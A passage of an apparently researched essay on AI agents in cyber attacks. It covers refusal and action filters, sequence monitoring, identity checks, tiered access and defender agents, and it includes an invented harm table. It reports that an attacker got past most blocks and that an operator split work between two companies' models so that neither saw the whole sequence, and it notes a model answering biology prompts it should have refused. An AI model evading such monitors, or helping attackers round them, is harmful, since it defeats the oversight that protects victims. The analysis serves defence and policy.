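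Anthropic expects the scaffolding that attackers build around a model to become the main difference between them. The state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, as did many medium-risk accounts, but it had also built software that let Claude Code carry out one stage after another. The group received the maximum risk score of 100. Building such software takes skill, but people who download it would need much less, as the free availability of Cairn suggests.

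### Safeguards against an agent that acts

Refusing to give information is a much less useful safeguard when the operator never asks for any. Nova Premier's refusals were also unreliable. When an outside company gave the model 120 sensitive biology prompts, it refused 17 per cent outright and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It directly answered 44 prompts that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Refusals still matter for laboratory work, where a novice needs instructions, and testers can measure them with prompts like these.

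Refusing actions matters more, because the agent can't take a step that the model refuses to generate. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some activities in real time, including ransomware development and large-scale data theft. A long attack gives such a filter many chances to detect it. If the filter caught only 5 per cent of harmful steps, independently of one another, it would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one in an attack with 100 such steps.

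Even if the filter wrongly blocked only one harmless step in 1,000, it would interrupt about 10 per cent of legitimate jobs with 100 steps. A single block may not end an attack either, since the OALABS attacker got past most of the blocks he encountered. Testers should therefore measure how often whole attacks fail, as well as how often the model refuses a step.

Single steps can also look the same in an attack and in honest work. The shop owner's agent and a thief's agent both copy files and read a customer database. Monitoring sequences of actions can reveal the difference, for example when an agent copies files and reads databases on 50 unrelated sites in a day. Anthropic is developing signals to detect agents that carry out many stages of an attack on their own. A company could test its monitoring by mixing records of known attacks with ordinary sessions and measuring how early it spots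 each attack. But if an operator divides the work between two companies' models, as the NorForge operator appears to have done, each company sees only part of the sequence.

Identity checks on accounts work regardless of what the operator knows. They help a company connect one person's sessions and ban that person permanently, and novices are often careless about staying anonymous. Their main weaknesses are stolen accounts and customers with no criminal record, as with the checks that sellers and platforms make. A company could test its checks by hiring people to try to open accounts under false names.

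Tiered access combines identity checks with limits on what each customer can do. Anthropic routes security work that could help either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, so that approved defenders can continue. Through Project Glasswing, it gives defenders its strongest model first and studies that model's hacking ability before any wide release. Tiering should work against novices, who would struggle to pass as security professionals. But it may also exclude small honest users, such as a shop owner who wants to test her own site.

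None of these safeguards applies when an attacker runs a model on their own computer. This is one reason *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) concludes that defenders need strong offensive agents to predict attacks. Safeguards on commercial models give people time to repair systems before open models catch up, which helps only if they make the repairs.

### Defenders with agents of their own

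Tests that measure only attacks leave out any help that AI gives defenders, so Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. They warn that such tests cost more and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. For Zero Energy, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median time and cost would take about 185 hours and $2,000 in model fees. One analyst watching all of them would need nearly five weeks of full-time work, and a fair test would need several analysts with more than one level of skill.

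Experts disagree about how easy agents are to detect. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Hugging Face quickly detected OpenAI's agents because they tried to find and exploit weaknesses on a large scale, taking 17,600 actions in four days, about three a minute. But *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, predicts that attacks by agents will be much harder to detect than traditional ones.

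Both could be right if the agent's visibility depends on its instructions. An agent told only to get in may try everything at once, while an expert would tell it to work slowly and stay hidden. The operator's understanding would then matter more against a defended network than Zero Energy can show. Researchers could test this by running the same agent against the same defenders with novice and expert instructions. Newer agents might hide without being told, which would remove the expert's advantage.

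Defenders are adopting agents too. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promises to use them for network defence, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. However, CyberScoop reports that Amazon had several outages linked to AI-made software changes and now requires senior engineers to approve such changes. Many attackers don't care if they break something, but defenders have to keep a system running while they repair it.

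Novices who want to protect themselves also get execution uplift. The shop owner could ask an agent to install updates and watch for intruders. But if nothing happens for a year, she can't tell whether the agent protected her or nobody tried to break in. A novice attacker can tell whether he got into an account, so he can learn from each attempt much faster than a novice defender can. The shop owner would do better to pay a hosting company whose specialists can check the agent's work for thousands of shops.

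*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025) concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the long run after a difficult transition, though it sells tools that both sides use.

### Whether novices add to total harm

A rough formula for the harm from one group of attackers is:

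harm = willing attackers × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success

The numbers below are invented, and they assume that agents bring in no new attackers.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Damage per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without agents | 100 | 10 | 50% | $1 million | $500 million |
| Novices without agents | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $0.4 million |
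| Experts with agents | 100 | 20 | 60% | $1 million | $1,200 million |
| Novices with agents | 10,000 | 20 | 5% | $20,000 | $200 million |

In this example, agents multiply the novices' harm by 500, but the experts still add more harm, $700 million compared with $200 million. The novices carry out 10,000 of the 11,200 successful attacks, however, so they account for most of the victims.

A common objection in biosecurity is that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift and comes first. Experts know what to ask a model and can judge its answers, so they get dangerous help from it before novices do. On this view, a developer that waits for a novice to succeed in a trial will act too late. Past attacks offer some support. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced science degrees. US investigators concluded that a senior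 army biodefence researcher posted the anthrax letters of 2001, though some scientists doubt it.

One reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. This assumes that experts are no more likely than others to want mass death, which these two cases give some reason to doubt. The number of novices also matters little if almost none of them can do the laboratory work. So the objection looks right for biological weapons for now, and developers should test how much models help trained people.

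It is weaker when an agent does all the steps, because a mediocre agent can help novices before it helps experts, as in the ten-step model. An expert with the same agent may still achieve more than a novice, particularly against a well-defended target.

**Defenders also have agents.** If better defence halved every attacker's success rate in the example, total harm would fall from $1,400 million to $700 million, still above the $500 million before agents. Defenders would have to cut success rates by about 64 per cent to cancel the increase. Protection would probably also be uneven, and the least protected small businesses are the easiest victims for novices.

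**Few people want to attack anyone.** In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 novices were willing to attack, the harm they caused would fall to $20 million. But agents let each willing person make many more attempts. The NorForge operator alone tried over 1,200 sites in about three weeks. At that rate, 167 people would make as many attempts as all the novices in the table.

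**Stolen access is hard to turn into money.** Attackers who earn nothing may give up, and if each novice stopped after four attempts, they would cause $40 million in harm. Victims suffer whether or not the attacker makes money. The attacker in the OALABS case harmed 14 companies and may have earned nothing. Agents may make this easier by going after money directly. NDTV reports that one of the other Cairn users stole a large amount of credit card data and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

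Published statistics can't yet show how much of the harm comes from novices. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In November 2026 it received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures do not separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones, and the November rise may partly reflect victims becoming quicker to notice or suspect AI.

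The NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, stressed that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He acknowledged that his advice was not new. It includes testing backups and better protecting administrators' accounts, but he wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.
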